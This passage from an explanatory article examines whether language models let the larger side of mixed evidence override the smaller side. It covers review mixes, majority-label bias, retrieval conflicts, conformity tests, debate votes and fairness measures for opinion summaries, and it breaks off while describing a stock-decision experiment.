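A model that has read seven positive reviews of a kettle and three negative ones will usually say that the kettle is good. That answer is consistent with several target rules, including a plain vote count. It shows majority dominance only if the three negative reviews moved the answer less than the target rule requires.

The tester needs a comparison, because some models react too weakly to everything they read. Suppose each review is right 70% of the time, so that each complaint should lower the log-odds by 0.85. If a model lowers them by 0.40 for each complaint and raises them by 0.40 for each favourable review, it is too cautious about all the reviews, not just those in the minority. A better test is to add one complaint to a mix of seven favourable reviews and two complaints, and one to a mix of two favourable reviews and seven complaints. The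 added complaint should lower the log-odds by 0.85 in both mixes. If it lowers them by 0.40 when most reviews are favourable and by 0.85 when most are complaints, the model is discounting complaints when they are outnumbered.

Published experiments mostly record which answer the model picked, so their results need more interpretation than this.

### The pull of the commonest label

*Majority-label bias* can produce the same pattern for a different reason. It arises when a prompt shows the model how to do a task by giving worked examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. The model tends to give a new input whichever label was most common among the examples. Unlike the reviews in a mix test, these examples aren't evidence about what the model is judging. Three film reviews labelled "positive" give no reason to think that a review of another film is positive too.

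In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others, half of which were positive. The model gave whichever label was more common among the four examples far too often. However, the order of the examples could override the count. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

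It can be reasonable for a model to favour the most common label somewhat. If the examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will face, and nine in ten are positive, most new inputs will probably be positive too, so the model should label doubtful cases positive. In the GPT-3 experiment, the new reviews were evenly split between positive and negative, so favouring the more common label only reduced accuracy.

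To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. To correct for the bias, they divided each label's probability for a real input by its probability for "N/A" and picked the label with the larger result. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

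A tester can apply the same idea to a mix test by keeping the ten kettle reviews but asking about a toaster that none of them mentions. If the answer becomes more favourable as the share of positive kettle reviews rises, part of the model's response to the mix comes from the tone or the labels in the prompt. This check matters most when each review has a printed star rating or label, because the prompt then looks much like a set of worked examples.

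The bias can also enter through the scoring. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about video clips matched the reference answers. They held 200 answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 58.0% when one of its examples was an acceptance, 55.0% or 55.5% when two were, and 86.0% when three were. The pattern was the same on a second set of questions, where the judge accepted 83.0% of the answers and humans accepted 63.5%.

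The judge therefore became more lenient when most of its examples were acceptances, but no stricter when most were rejections. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept, so the extra rejections had to offset that tendency before they could make it stricter. The evidence is thin because each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. Testers who use a language model to score a mix test would still do well to balance the examples they give it.

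### Two passages against one

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran an early mix test on factual questions. They first asked each model a question without any documents and kept its answer and a passage it wrote to support it. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. To vary the amount of evidence, the researchers added more passages, some from Wikipedia, and shuffled the order. The model could choose its original answer, the other answer or "uncertain".

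The table shows how often four of the eight models chose the remembered answer, as a percentage of the trials in which they chose either answer. The questions come from PopQA, a set built from facts about people, places and works. Each mix gives the passages for the remembered answer first.

| Model | 0:2 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:2 | 2:1 | 2:0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
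| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that models generally choose the side with more evidence, but their figures show a weaker tendency than strict majority voting. A majority voter would score 0 at 1:2 and 100 at 2:1, while ChatGPT scored 30.0 and 86.2. GPT-4 sided with the outnumbered passage in half of the trials at 1:2.

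For most models, the lone passage had a large effect. Adding one passage for the remembered answer to two against it raised ChatGPT's score from 3.7 to 30.0 and GPT-4's from 8.9 to 50.3. Adding one passage against the remembered answer to two in its favour lowered the scores by only 13.6 and 8.8 points, because the models favoured the remembered answer. PaLM2, a Google model, was the exception. Its score stayed at 15.8 when the lone supporting passage was added, as it would if the majority dominated completely. This pattern did not hold on a second set of questions, which required several steps of reasoning, where the same change raised its score from 18.1 to 52.9.

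A score of 30 also doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.30. It may have followed the majority outright on 70% of the questions and its memory on the rest, and the average would look just as gradual. The right score is unclear too, because ChatGPT wrote many of the rival passages, so two of them are hardly independent evidence, and its remembered answers were unreliable. Without documents, it answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly.

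A model can also agree with the majority because it already held the same view. In Naphade's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer as the majority of the documents on 69% of the questions, but reading them changed its answer on only 12.1%. If both figures describe the same answers, the model already agreed with the majority on at least about 57% of the questions before reading the documents, perhaps because its training data included similar pages.

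### Two correct answers with unequal support

Majority dominance is easier to recognize when both sides are right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. If a model is asked when Michael Jordan was born, and the documents cover both the basketball player and a professor of the same name, it should give both birth years. Adding documents about the player doesn't make the professor's year less correct, so the right answer stays the same whatever the mix.

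Wang and colleagues took 200 questions, each with two correct answers, from their RAMDocs dataset. For each question, they kept one document supporting one answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. All the documents were accurate and relevant. Llama-3.3-70B received them in a single prompt, and its response was counted as correct only if it included both answers and no false one. Its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew.

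The researchers think the model increasingly left out the answer supported by only one document. That would be a clear case of dominance, since extra documents about one Michael Jordan are no reason to leave out the other. But the prompt also grew from two documents to four, and a longer prompt could cause some omissions by itself. A 2:2 mix, which has as many documents as 1:3, would separate the two explanations.

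The drop was smaller when Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated for up to three rounds, and a further call to the model combined their answers. Each copy forms its first answer from a single document, so the copy that reads the only document about the professor does not also see the second and third documents about the player at that stage.

The loss was far larger in a related experiment by Wang and colleagues, which started from two correct answers with one document each and added one to three documents that supported a false answer. The score of the single-prompt method fell by 46%. This drop can't all be attributed to the growing size of the false side, because a response earned no credit if it included the false answer, even alongside both correct ones. A model that listed every answer in its documents would fail once the first false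 document was added, when each of the three answers had one document.

### Seven peers and a growing number of dissenters

The items in a mix test can also be other people's answers, given without reasons. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others agree on a wrong answer. Twelve open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the letters that seven scripted participants had chosen. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. They varied how many of the seven gave the right answer and recorded how often the model switched to the wrong answer that the others shared.

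| Models | 0:7 | 1:6 | 2:5 | 3:4 | 4:3 | 5:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (27 billion parameters or more) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Medium (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% | – |
| Small (up to 4 billion) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% | – |
| Small, with reasoning before the answer | 14.3% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Each mix in the table lists the participants with the right answer first. Large models adopted the wrong answer less often from the first dissenter onwards. Small and medium models hardly improved until the dissenters approached a majority, which Soffer and colleagues interpret as a counting rule in which a model drops the wrong answer once that answer is outnumbered. By contrast, in Asch's experiments with people, a single dissenter cut the rate of adopting the wrong answer from about 32% to 5.5%.

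A model that weighs evidence can also show a sharp drop near the middle, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model is counting. Suppose the model treats all seven participants as equally reliable. Opposite answers then cancel, and the model should adopt the wrong answer only if the surplus of wrong participants outweighs its own reasons for the right one. That surplus is five with one dissenter, three with two, and one with three, and it disappears with four. A model that is barely sure of its own answer should therefore return to it only at the fourth dissenter, as a vote counter would. Small models were probably often barely sure, since a question counted even if the model had guessed the right answer, and a pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

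The rise at the first dissenter is harder to defend, because an extra vote for the right answer should never make a model more likely to choose the wrong one. In medium models the rate rose from 10.4% to 13.5%, and five of the twelve models showed a similar rise. But the average across all twelve barely changed, so part of the rise may be noise.

When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the small models' curve declined gradually instead of dropping sharply. Reasoning roughly halved their rate at 0:7 but raised it from 3.5% to 9.9% at 4:3. The majority was right at 4:3, so some of these errors probably came from the models' own reasoning and not from the other participants.

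### Is following the majority a fault?

People who object to this behaviour usually have an argument like the following in mind:

1. The model tends to give the answer that has more items behind it.
2. The items on the smaller side bear on the question.
3. In cases like these, the number of items on each side is a poor guide to the truth.
4. The prompt contains a better guide, and the model could have used it.

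**Conclusion:** the model makes mistakes that it could have avoided by giving the smaller side more weight.

The experiments with documents and with scripted participants support the claim that the number of inputs on each side sways a model's answers, at least to a degree. People rarely doubt that the smaller side is relevant, because testers choose items that bear on the question. They disagree about whether the counts mislead and whether the model has anything better to go on.

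Debates between models give good evidence for siding with the majority when a reader knows only how the answers split. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 benchmark questions, first separately and then through two rounds of debate. The final answers split 2:1 on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on only 175 of those, or 25.5%. Always trusting the dissenter would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

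How much more reliable the majority is than the dissenter depends on the subject. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the dissenter was right in 14.0% of the splits. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, the figure was 47.0%, so the majority was hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

The debaters' errors also overlapped. On yes-or-no questions, three independent voters who are each right 74.5% of the time would produce the same overall figure, with the dissenter right in 25.5% of splits, but all three would be wrong on only 1.7% of questions. In the debates, all three final answers were wrong on 15.7% of questions. Models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, and the debate also let these three influence one another's answers. Adding more such models to the larger side should therefore raise a reader's confidence much less than adding independent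 sources would.

He and colleagues also tested whether the debate transcripts could identify the right answer more reliably than the majority vote. GPT-4o read them and overruled the majority 164 times, correctly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. A small statistical classifier did better, using features such as how much agreement each side's reasoning attracted and whether the dissenter kept bringing new arguments. It overruled the majority 48 times, correctly in 39 of them, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, which inflates the result. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

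The transcripts did contain more useful information than the count, but GPT-4o would have done better to keep the majority's answer. A model that can't tell a good dissent from a bad one should defer to the majority. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge such transcripts more accurately.

Human experts overrule the majority fairly often. *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Lau and Hovy, 2024) studied meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer weighs the reviewers' reports on a scientific paper and explains the decision to accept or reject it. In PeerSum, a collection of meta-reviews, 23.7% of decisions differed from a majority vote of the reviewers' ratings. In one example, reviewers called a paper's novelty low, and its authors replied that the combination of methods was new. The meta-reviewer agreed that the separate parts were not novel but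 thought their use on this problem was.

The 23.7% figure probably overstates how often meta-reviewers go against the reviewers, because it counts any rating of 5 or more as a vote to accept, and on some conferences' scales a 5 means the paper falls slightly short. The data also don't establish that the departures were correct. Still, meta-reviewers read the arguments and the authors' replies as well as the ratings. A model given the same material has the same reasons to depart from the vote count, and if it never does, it is probably not using the arguments.

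Counting looks most dangerous in fact-checking, because several unreliable websites can repeat a false story that one reliable source corrects. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which a web search returned both supporting and refuting pages. In one of their methods, a model answered "yes" or "no" from each retrieved paragraph separately, and the most common answer became the final one. If every paragraph counts equally, this method must fail whenever misleading sources outnumber reliable ones.

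Majority voting nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the four basic methods, at about 80% for each of the three models tested, because 486 of the 611 claims were false. A program that always answered "no" would have done about as well. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the vote recognized only 2 of the 125 true claims with each model. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy on the two classes, so a constant answer always scores 50%, and the voting method would have scored about 51%. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses this measure for records in which one answer is far more common than the other.

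Ge and colleagues say voting did poorly because misleading material is over-represented in the search results. That can't be the whole explanation, since misleading pages would have to outnumber reliable ones for almost every true claim. More likely, the models tended to answer "no" when a single paragraph didn't confirm the claim, and the vote added up those answers. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often unreliable majorities occur or how much damage they do.

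Its results on source quality are more relevant to whether the model had a better guide than the larger side. Attaching expert ratings of each source to the paragraphs raised Llama-3.1's macro-F1 for a direct answer only from 66.1 to 68.0. The study's annotators also found the sources hard to judge, and rated as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that a media-rating website had flagged as unreliable. When a source's quality isn't clear from its text or its name, following the larger side may be the best a model can do.

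### A result that would show dominance

To establish dominance, an experimenter needs a case where the smaller side has the better evidence and the prompt gives enough information to work that out. The kettle praised by seven casual buyers and faulted by three long-term testers can serve as that case. The prompt states that each buyer is right 60% of the time, that the reviewers' errors are independent, and that the kettle was equally likely to be good or bad before the reviews. Only the testers' stated reliability varies. If they are also right 60% of the time, the kettle is probably good. Once their reliability passes 72%, their combined evidence outweighs the buyers', and the model's verdict should change.

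A model that follows the majority because majorities are usually informative should change its verdict somewhere above 72%, perhaps a little late, whereas a model that only counts how many are on each side will never change it. The experiment needs two controls. One sets a single buyer against a single tester, to confirm that the model can use the stated reliabilities. The other swaps the verdicts, so that the testers praise the kettle and the buyers complain, to rule out a general bias towards praise or criticism.

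This test avoids the ambiguity in Schuster and colleagues' results on government and social media sources because the prompt states how reliable each source is. If a model believes one tester over one buyer, but sides with seven buyers against three testers who are right 90% of the time, whichever group gives the praise, then it has let the count override evidence it was able to use.

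## When a summary leaves the smaller side out

Unlike a one-word verdict, a written summary also gives reasons, so it can fail in two ways. Its overall verdict may not fit the mix, which is the fault that the film-review experiment and the short-answer tests are meant to detect. The verdict may also be right while the smaller side's reasons are missing. If reviews of a kettle are positive and negative in a 7:3 mix, "good, with some reservations" is a fair verdict, but a shopper can't tell from it whether the reservations concern the colour or a leak.

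Suppose all seven positive reviews praise how quickly the kettle boils, and the three negative ones complain about a leaking base, a sticking lid and noise. A classifier scores the sentiment of each sentence in a summary from 0 to 1. The tester then compares the average score with 0.70, the share of positive reviews.

| Summary | Sentence scores | Average | Complaints mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
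| It boils quickly. It is a decent kettle, though not an outstanding one. | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.70 | 0 of 3 |
| It boils quickly. The base leaks. The lid sticks. It is noisy. | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| Seven of ten buyers liked it, mostly for its quick boil. The other three each had a different complaint: a leaking base, a sticking lid and noise. | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |

The "decent kettle" summary passes the sentiment test perfectly but omits every complaint. The four-sentence list mentions each complaint once but gives no numbers, so a reader could easily think most buyers had trouble. The summary that gives the counts is the most useful of the three, but it misses the sentiment target by 0.20.

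Soon after their launch, Amazon's AI-written review summaries overstated some minority complaints and left out others. Bloomberg checked dozens of them, as reported in The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023). The summary for a board game with more than 500 ratings spent about a third of its length on doubts about ease of use, which only four reviews had raised. The summary for a backpack with 21,315 ratings left out its cheap straps, which more than 900 customers had complained about. The complaints amounted to under 1% of ratings for the game and about 4% for the backpack, but their shares of written reviews are probably higher, because many customers leave a rating without any text.

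### Measuring coverage

To detect missing complaints, a tester has to compare the summary with the individual reviews. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, use a score called *Equal Coverage*. An entailment model, which is a program that estimates whether one text supports another, checks each review against each sentence of the summary. A review's coverage, pᵢ, is the average probability that it supports a sentence. Subtracting the average coverage of all the reviews gives cᵢ, which is positive for reviews that the summary covers unusually well. With K sides, the score is

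EC = (1/K) Σₖ |average of cᵢ over the reviews on side k|,

and lower is fairer.

In the "decent kettle" summary, each positive review supports one of the two sentences, so its coverage is 0.50. The complaints support neither, so their coverage is 0. Average coverage is 0.35, the two sides differ from it by 0.15 and −0.35, and the score is 0.25. In the four-sentence list, every review supports exactly one sentence and has a coverage of 0.25, so the score is a perfect 0. Equal Coverage therefore detects the omission but not the exaggeration. It may also undervalue the summary with the counts, since no single review supports the statement that seven out of ten buyers were pleased.

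A companion score, *Coverage Parity*, averages cᵢ for each side over a collection of summaries before taking the absolute value. It shows whether a system consistently favours one side. A system that dropped the complaints about one kettle and the praise for another could still score well.

Evaluators also have to decide how much space each side should get, and their choice can reverse a ranking of models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) scores 12 open models for political bias in news summaries on two measures, equal fairness and ratio fairness. Gemma-3 12B was the least biased model on equal fairness but the most biased on ratio fairness. Llama-3 70B was the most biased on equal fairness but among the least biased on ratio fairness.

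### Training against one-sided summaries

In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the sentiment of product summaries with that of the Amazon reviews they were based on. They plotted each product as a point and found that several summarizers of the time exaggerated the prevailing opinion. When most reviews were positive, the summaries tended to be even more positive.

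As a remedy, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes summaries, receives a score for each and adjusts to earn higher scores. The reward was

R = αR_P + βR_C + γR_L,

where R_P is the negative of the gap in sentiment between summary and reviews, R_C is their similarity in content, R_L is grammatical fluency, and α, β and γ are weights. For Flan-T5-large, a small model, the typical gap (root mean square) fell from 0.215 to 0.182. GPT-4, without this training, had a gap of 0.201.

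Human-written summaries had a gap of 0.179, but they came from professional review websites, so their writers weren't trying to match these particular customers. Rewarding sentiment alone brought the model's gap down to 0.155, below the human figure, but the score for word overlap with the human summaries also dropped, from 29.2 to 25.2. Training a model this way does little to discourage the "decent kettle" summary.

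Retraining with the full reward brought back some complaints. For a pair of hiking boots, the original model wrote only praise, while the retrained one added, "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use." But the sentiment term would have rewarded almost any critical sentence, whether or not it described the most common or most serious complaint.

Summarizing can also change the sentiment of a single review, where there is no smaller side to leave out. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. Between 14.5% and 34.5% of the summaries fell into a different sentiment category from the review, most often moving from positive to neutral. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models play down praise, the opposite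 of what Lei and colleagues found. But Amazon reviews are usually mostly positive, and if these were too, more of them could move from positive to neutral than in any other direction. In a mix test, also summarizing each review separately would show how much of a shift comes from rewording and how much from combining the reviews.

Li and colleagues trained a model on coverage instead of sentiment. Their method, FairPO, first has the model summarize a set of documents and finds which side the summary covers best and which it covers worst. It then deletes a few documents from the best-covered side and asks for a new summary, and does the same for the worst-covered side. FairPO trains the model to imitate whichever of the three summaries has the best Equal Coverage score and to avoid the one with the worst. It gives extra weight to examples that correct a consistent lean towards one side.

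Averaged over product reviews and two sets of tweets, Llama-3.1-8B's Equal Coverage score improved from 5.14 to 4.53 and its Coverage Parity score from 1.30 to 0.50. Human judges compared 30 pairs of summaries and found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from a standard training method fairer in 9. Because the four-sentence list gets a perfect Equal Coverage score, FairPO could also teach a model to make rare complaints look common.

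### A thousand opinions in one summary

People on the same side often have different reasons, and a summary can include some and drop the rest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) therefore scores how well a summary reflects each person's opinion. Its main benchmark has 300 written opinions on each of ten questions. To examine minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and how AI had changed people's lives.

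They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, a program converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning. Within each stance on tariffs and each of eight AI topics, it picked out the 10% of opinions most isolated from similar texts. Models then summarized all 1,000 opinions, and a scoring program rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

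| Group compared with everyone else | Shortfall on tariffs | Shortfall on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions the program found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Opinions chosen at random differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. People who called their own view unusual got lower scores from every model's summaries. The opinions the program picked out got lower scores from most models' summaries. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the ten questions with 300 opinions each, those opinions got lower scores from all 18 models, by 0.031 to 0.040.

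On the five-point scale that human raters used, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point and a gap of 0.03 is about a quarter of a point, because the researchers compressed a range of eight points into the 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores.

The two methods found mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. People who considered their view unusual often wrote something ordinary, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. The program picked out rare ideas, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race.

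Neither group is the minority side of a mix. The program searched within each stance, so the unusual opinions it found on tariffs include some from the most popular stance. So a summary could report supporters and opponents in proportion and still score poorly on these opinions. The study is evidence that models leave out uncommon reasons, which is a different fault from letting the larger side decide the verdict.

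Some of the gap is unavoidable, since a short summary of a thousand opinions needn't mention that one participant uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The scoring program is a bigger concern. The researchers trained it on ratings from people who had written their own opinion and then judged a summary, but its scores for representation correlate with human ratings at only about 0.5. It may give low scores to odd or hesitant opinions whatever the summary contains, and the comparison with random opinions can't rule this out. A better check would be to write summaries that plainly include the unusual opinions and see whether those opinions then score as high as the others.

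### Three remedies that don't retrain the summarizer

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those frequencies. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested this in *REFER* on sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were balanced, and the rest were split 75:25 in one direction or the other.

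The counting instruction had mixed results on its own, but it worked better when the prompt also asked the model to think step by step or to be fair. With step-by-step prompts, adding the instruction reduced GPT-4o-mini's share of unfair review summaries from 55.2% to 51.4%. On another measure, the instruction made the small Llama-3.1-8B less fair. In an example that Huang and colleagues examined, that model gave its assessment without counting, while the 70-billion-parameter version counted first.

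When the researchers put the true counts in the prompt, the summaries were fairer than with any other prompt, so part of the problem is that the models don't work out the proportions themselves. But stating the proportions can make summaries worse in other ways. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a prompt based on the distribution of opinions made Gemma-2-9B's summaries much less fluent, relevant and accurate.

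For the tweets, the share of unfair summaries was almost exactly 66.67% for nearly every model and prompt. Two thirds of the sets had a 75:25 split, so the models probably summarized the balanced sets fairly and all the others unfairly. Models would get the same rate whether they always gave both sides equal space or exaggerated the larger side, so the rate alone can't show which fault they had.

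A second remedy is to choose what to report before writing the summary. Aghaebe and colleagues used a model to extract each film critic's opinion on seven aspects, including plot, script and pacing. They then used a formula to find the combination of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics as a group, and used a language model only to put those verdicts into words.

The formula can itself remove the smaller side. Suppose seven kettle reviews call the lid good and three call it bad. If the formula simply adds up the disagreements, "good" conflicts with three reviews and "bad" with seven, so the summary includes only "good" and omits the complaints. This is a majority vote on each aspect. If the seven reviews praise only the speed and the three criticize only the lid, the summary keeps both points because no review contradicts either. Separating the aspects therefore protects the smaller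 side only when the two sides discuss different aspects.

The gains went mostly to weak models. Llama-3.2-3B's score for coverage of opinions rose from 1.45 out of ten, when it merged all the reviews itself, to 6.89. For the higher score, a 72-billion-parameter model had already read the reviews and extracted the opinions. The lower score was partly due to small Llama models often producing incomplete or broken text. With a prompt that first asked questions about the reviews, the same model scored 4.30. GPT-5's coverage fell slightly, from 7.03 to 6.88, and its score for showing disagreement between critics fell from 6.66 to 5.13. For a strong model, merging the opinions first may discard disagreements that it would otherwise have reported.

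The remaining approach changes the model's input. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) classifies every review by sentiment, topic and emotion, then selects 20 that match the full set's proportions. GPT-5's summaries of these 20 scored 0.85 to 0.87 for similarity to its summaries of the full set, compared with 0.77 for 20 random reviews. Using the selected reviews shortened the input by about 97.5%.

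This is a good result for cost but weak evidence about omission. Summaries of the sample are scored against GPT-5's own summary of the full set, so if that summary leaves out the complaints, a summary of the sample scores better by leaving them out too.

### Reports that hide a disagreement

A report can also mention a disputed point and present only one side of it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this by splitting a report into individual claims and checking each against every source. A source can support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. The first of their two scores is the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict. The second takes, for each claim,

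contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources),

and averages this over the claims. Lower is better on both.

If seven reviews support the claim that the kettle is reliable and three contradict it, the claim counts as conflicted and has a ratio of 0.3. The method counts a source as supporting a claim even if the source supports only part of it. All ten reviews therefore support the claim that most buyers find the kettle reliable but some report leaks, and that claim's ratio is 0.

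Liu and colleagues had three models each write 100 short reports from web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. With a plain prompt, 51% of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were conflicted, as were 53% of GPT-5.4-Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points. A longer list of rules for handling conflict raised Qwen3-32B's figure to 56%.

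These percentages probably overstate how often the reports mislead. A report might state in one sentence that seven buyers call the kettle reliable and in the next that three say it leaks. Each sentence becomes a separate claim that the other side contradicts, so a balanced passage scores badly. The researchers suspect that the detailed rules didn't help for this reason, since they require models to attribute each statement to its source.

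ConflictScore also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. None of the ten reviews disputes "It boils quickly", so a summary containing only that sentence gets a perfect score while omitting every complaint. Testers who use the score need a coverage measure as well.

### One electric shock in 500 reviews

All of these remedies assume to some extent that a good summary reflects the balance of opinion in its sources. The strongest argument for this is that readers take a summary as a guide to what is typical. An adviser to Amazon sellers told Bloomberg that it isn't fair to present a handful of negative reviews as a consistent theme.

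Suppose a kettle has 500 reviews. In 349 the buyers are happy, in 150 they complain that the lid sticks, and in one the buyer reports an electric shock. A strictly proportional summary of 100 words would give the shock a fifth of a word. But a shopper cares about the likely cost of each problem, not only how often it occurs. If a sticking lid is a $2 nuisance that affects 30% of buyers, its expected cost is $0.60 per buyer. If a shock causes an average of $50,000 in harm and affects one buyer in 500, its expected cost is $100. Even if the report has only a one in ten chance of being genuine, its expected cost is $10, so the shock belongs in the summary ahead of the lid.

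Most of the methods above would let a summary leave out the shock. A summary that mentions the lid but not the shock can still have the right sentiment, and its Equal Coverage score barely changes because one review has little effect on the average of 151 complaints. Merging opinions by aspect would keep the shock only if someone had included electrical safety in the list of aspects.

A sample chosen to be representative can be more likely than a random one to miss a small group of reviews. In the simplest version of Marozzo and Iannicelli's method, each topic gets a number of places equal to its share of the reviews times 20, rounded to the nearest whole number, so a topic in fewer than 2.5% of reviews gets none. If 12 of 500 reviews reported shocks and the software gave shocks their own topic, the sample would exclude all 12. Twenty reviews drawn at random would include at least one of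 them about 39% of the time. Marozzo and Iannicelli suggest letting analysts prioritize safety issues as future work.

A summary should accurately convey how common a problem is, but frequency alone shouldn't determine what it includes. The seriousness and credibility of a report also matter. "One of 500 reviewers reported an electric shock" gives the warning without suggesting that shocks are common. Amazon's summary for a set of mason jars mentioned rusting lids, which 16 customers had reported among more than 3,000 ratings. Whether the summary exaggerated the problem depends on whether the rust was cosmetic or could spoil food, but it should have given the number in either case.

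A tester can find out which rule a model follows by keeping the mix fixed and changing only what the rare review reports. In one prompt, one reviewer out of 500 describes an electric shock. In another, the same reviewer complains, at the same length, that the price sticker was hard to peel off. A model that mentions the shock but not the sticker is taking seriousness into account. If it leaves out both, it is probably selecting by frequency, or it may have missed the review. Asking it whether any reviewer reported a shock would help tell these explanations apart.

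## When a model's own prior view decides

A model's *prior view* is the answer it would give without any reviews. For example, it may rate a well-known brand's kettles as good. When the reviews are almost evenly split between positive and negative, the prior view can decide the verdict, and a tester who doesn't know the prior view can easily misread the result.

Suppose three models read the same five reviews of a kettle, two positive and three negative, and all three correctly treat each review as 70% reliable. They differ only in how likely they thought the kettle was to be good before reading the reviews.

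| Prior view | Before reading | After 2:3 | After 3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the kettle | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Doubts the kettle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

All three models gave every review the same weight, but their prior views of the kettle affected their verdicts. At 2:3, the model that favours the kettle still calls it good, which could look as if it gives extra weight to the two positive reviews or discounts the three complaints. The doubting model calls the kettle bad with near certainty, which could look as if it ignores the positive reviews. At 3:2, the doubting model still calls the kettle bad, in line with the minority of reviews.

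On the log-odds scale, a prior view adds a constant to every answer, so it shifts the response curve sideways without changing its steepness. With five reviews, the neutral model switches its verdict at a positive share of 0.50, the favourable model at 0.34 and the doubting model at 0.66. With twenty reviews, the favourable model switches at 0.46 and the doubting model at 0.54, because the lead needed to offset the prior view is the same number of reviews but a smaller share of the total.

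Prior views should therefore matter less as the number of items grows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments whose results fit this prediction. Models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when a single passage contradicted it, but less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the number of passages may not explain the whole gap.

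### Buying and selling 427 stocks

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for models' prior views in investment decisions. The researchers chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index for five years, so that the models would probably know them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote eight arguments about each company, four for buying its stock and four for selling it, for a total of 3,416. Each argument described a fictional event or figure and included a prediction that it would move the stock price by exactly 5%. For example, one argument for selling eBay was that higher marketing costs would reduce its profit margin.

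Six other models read selections of these arguments and had to answer "buy" or "sell", with no option to hold. The first prompts had equal numbers of arguments on each side. Each model judged each stock ten times, with the arguments in a new random order each time. Its preference score for a stock was the absolute difference between its number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten.

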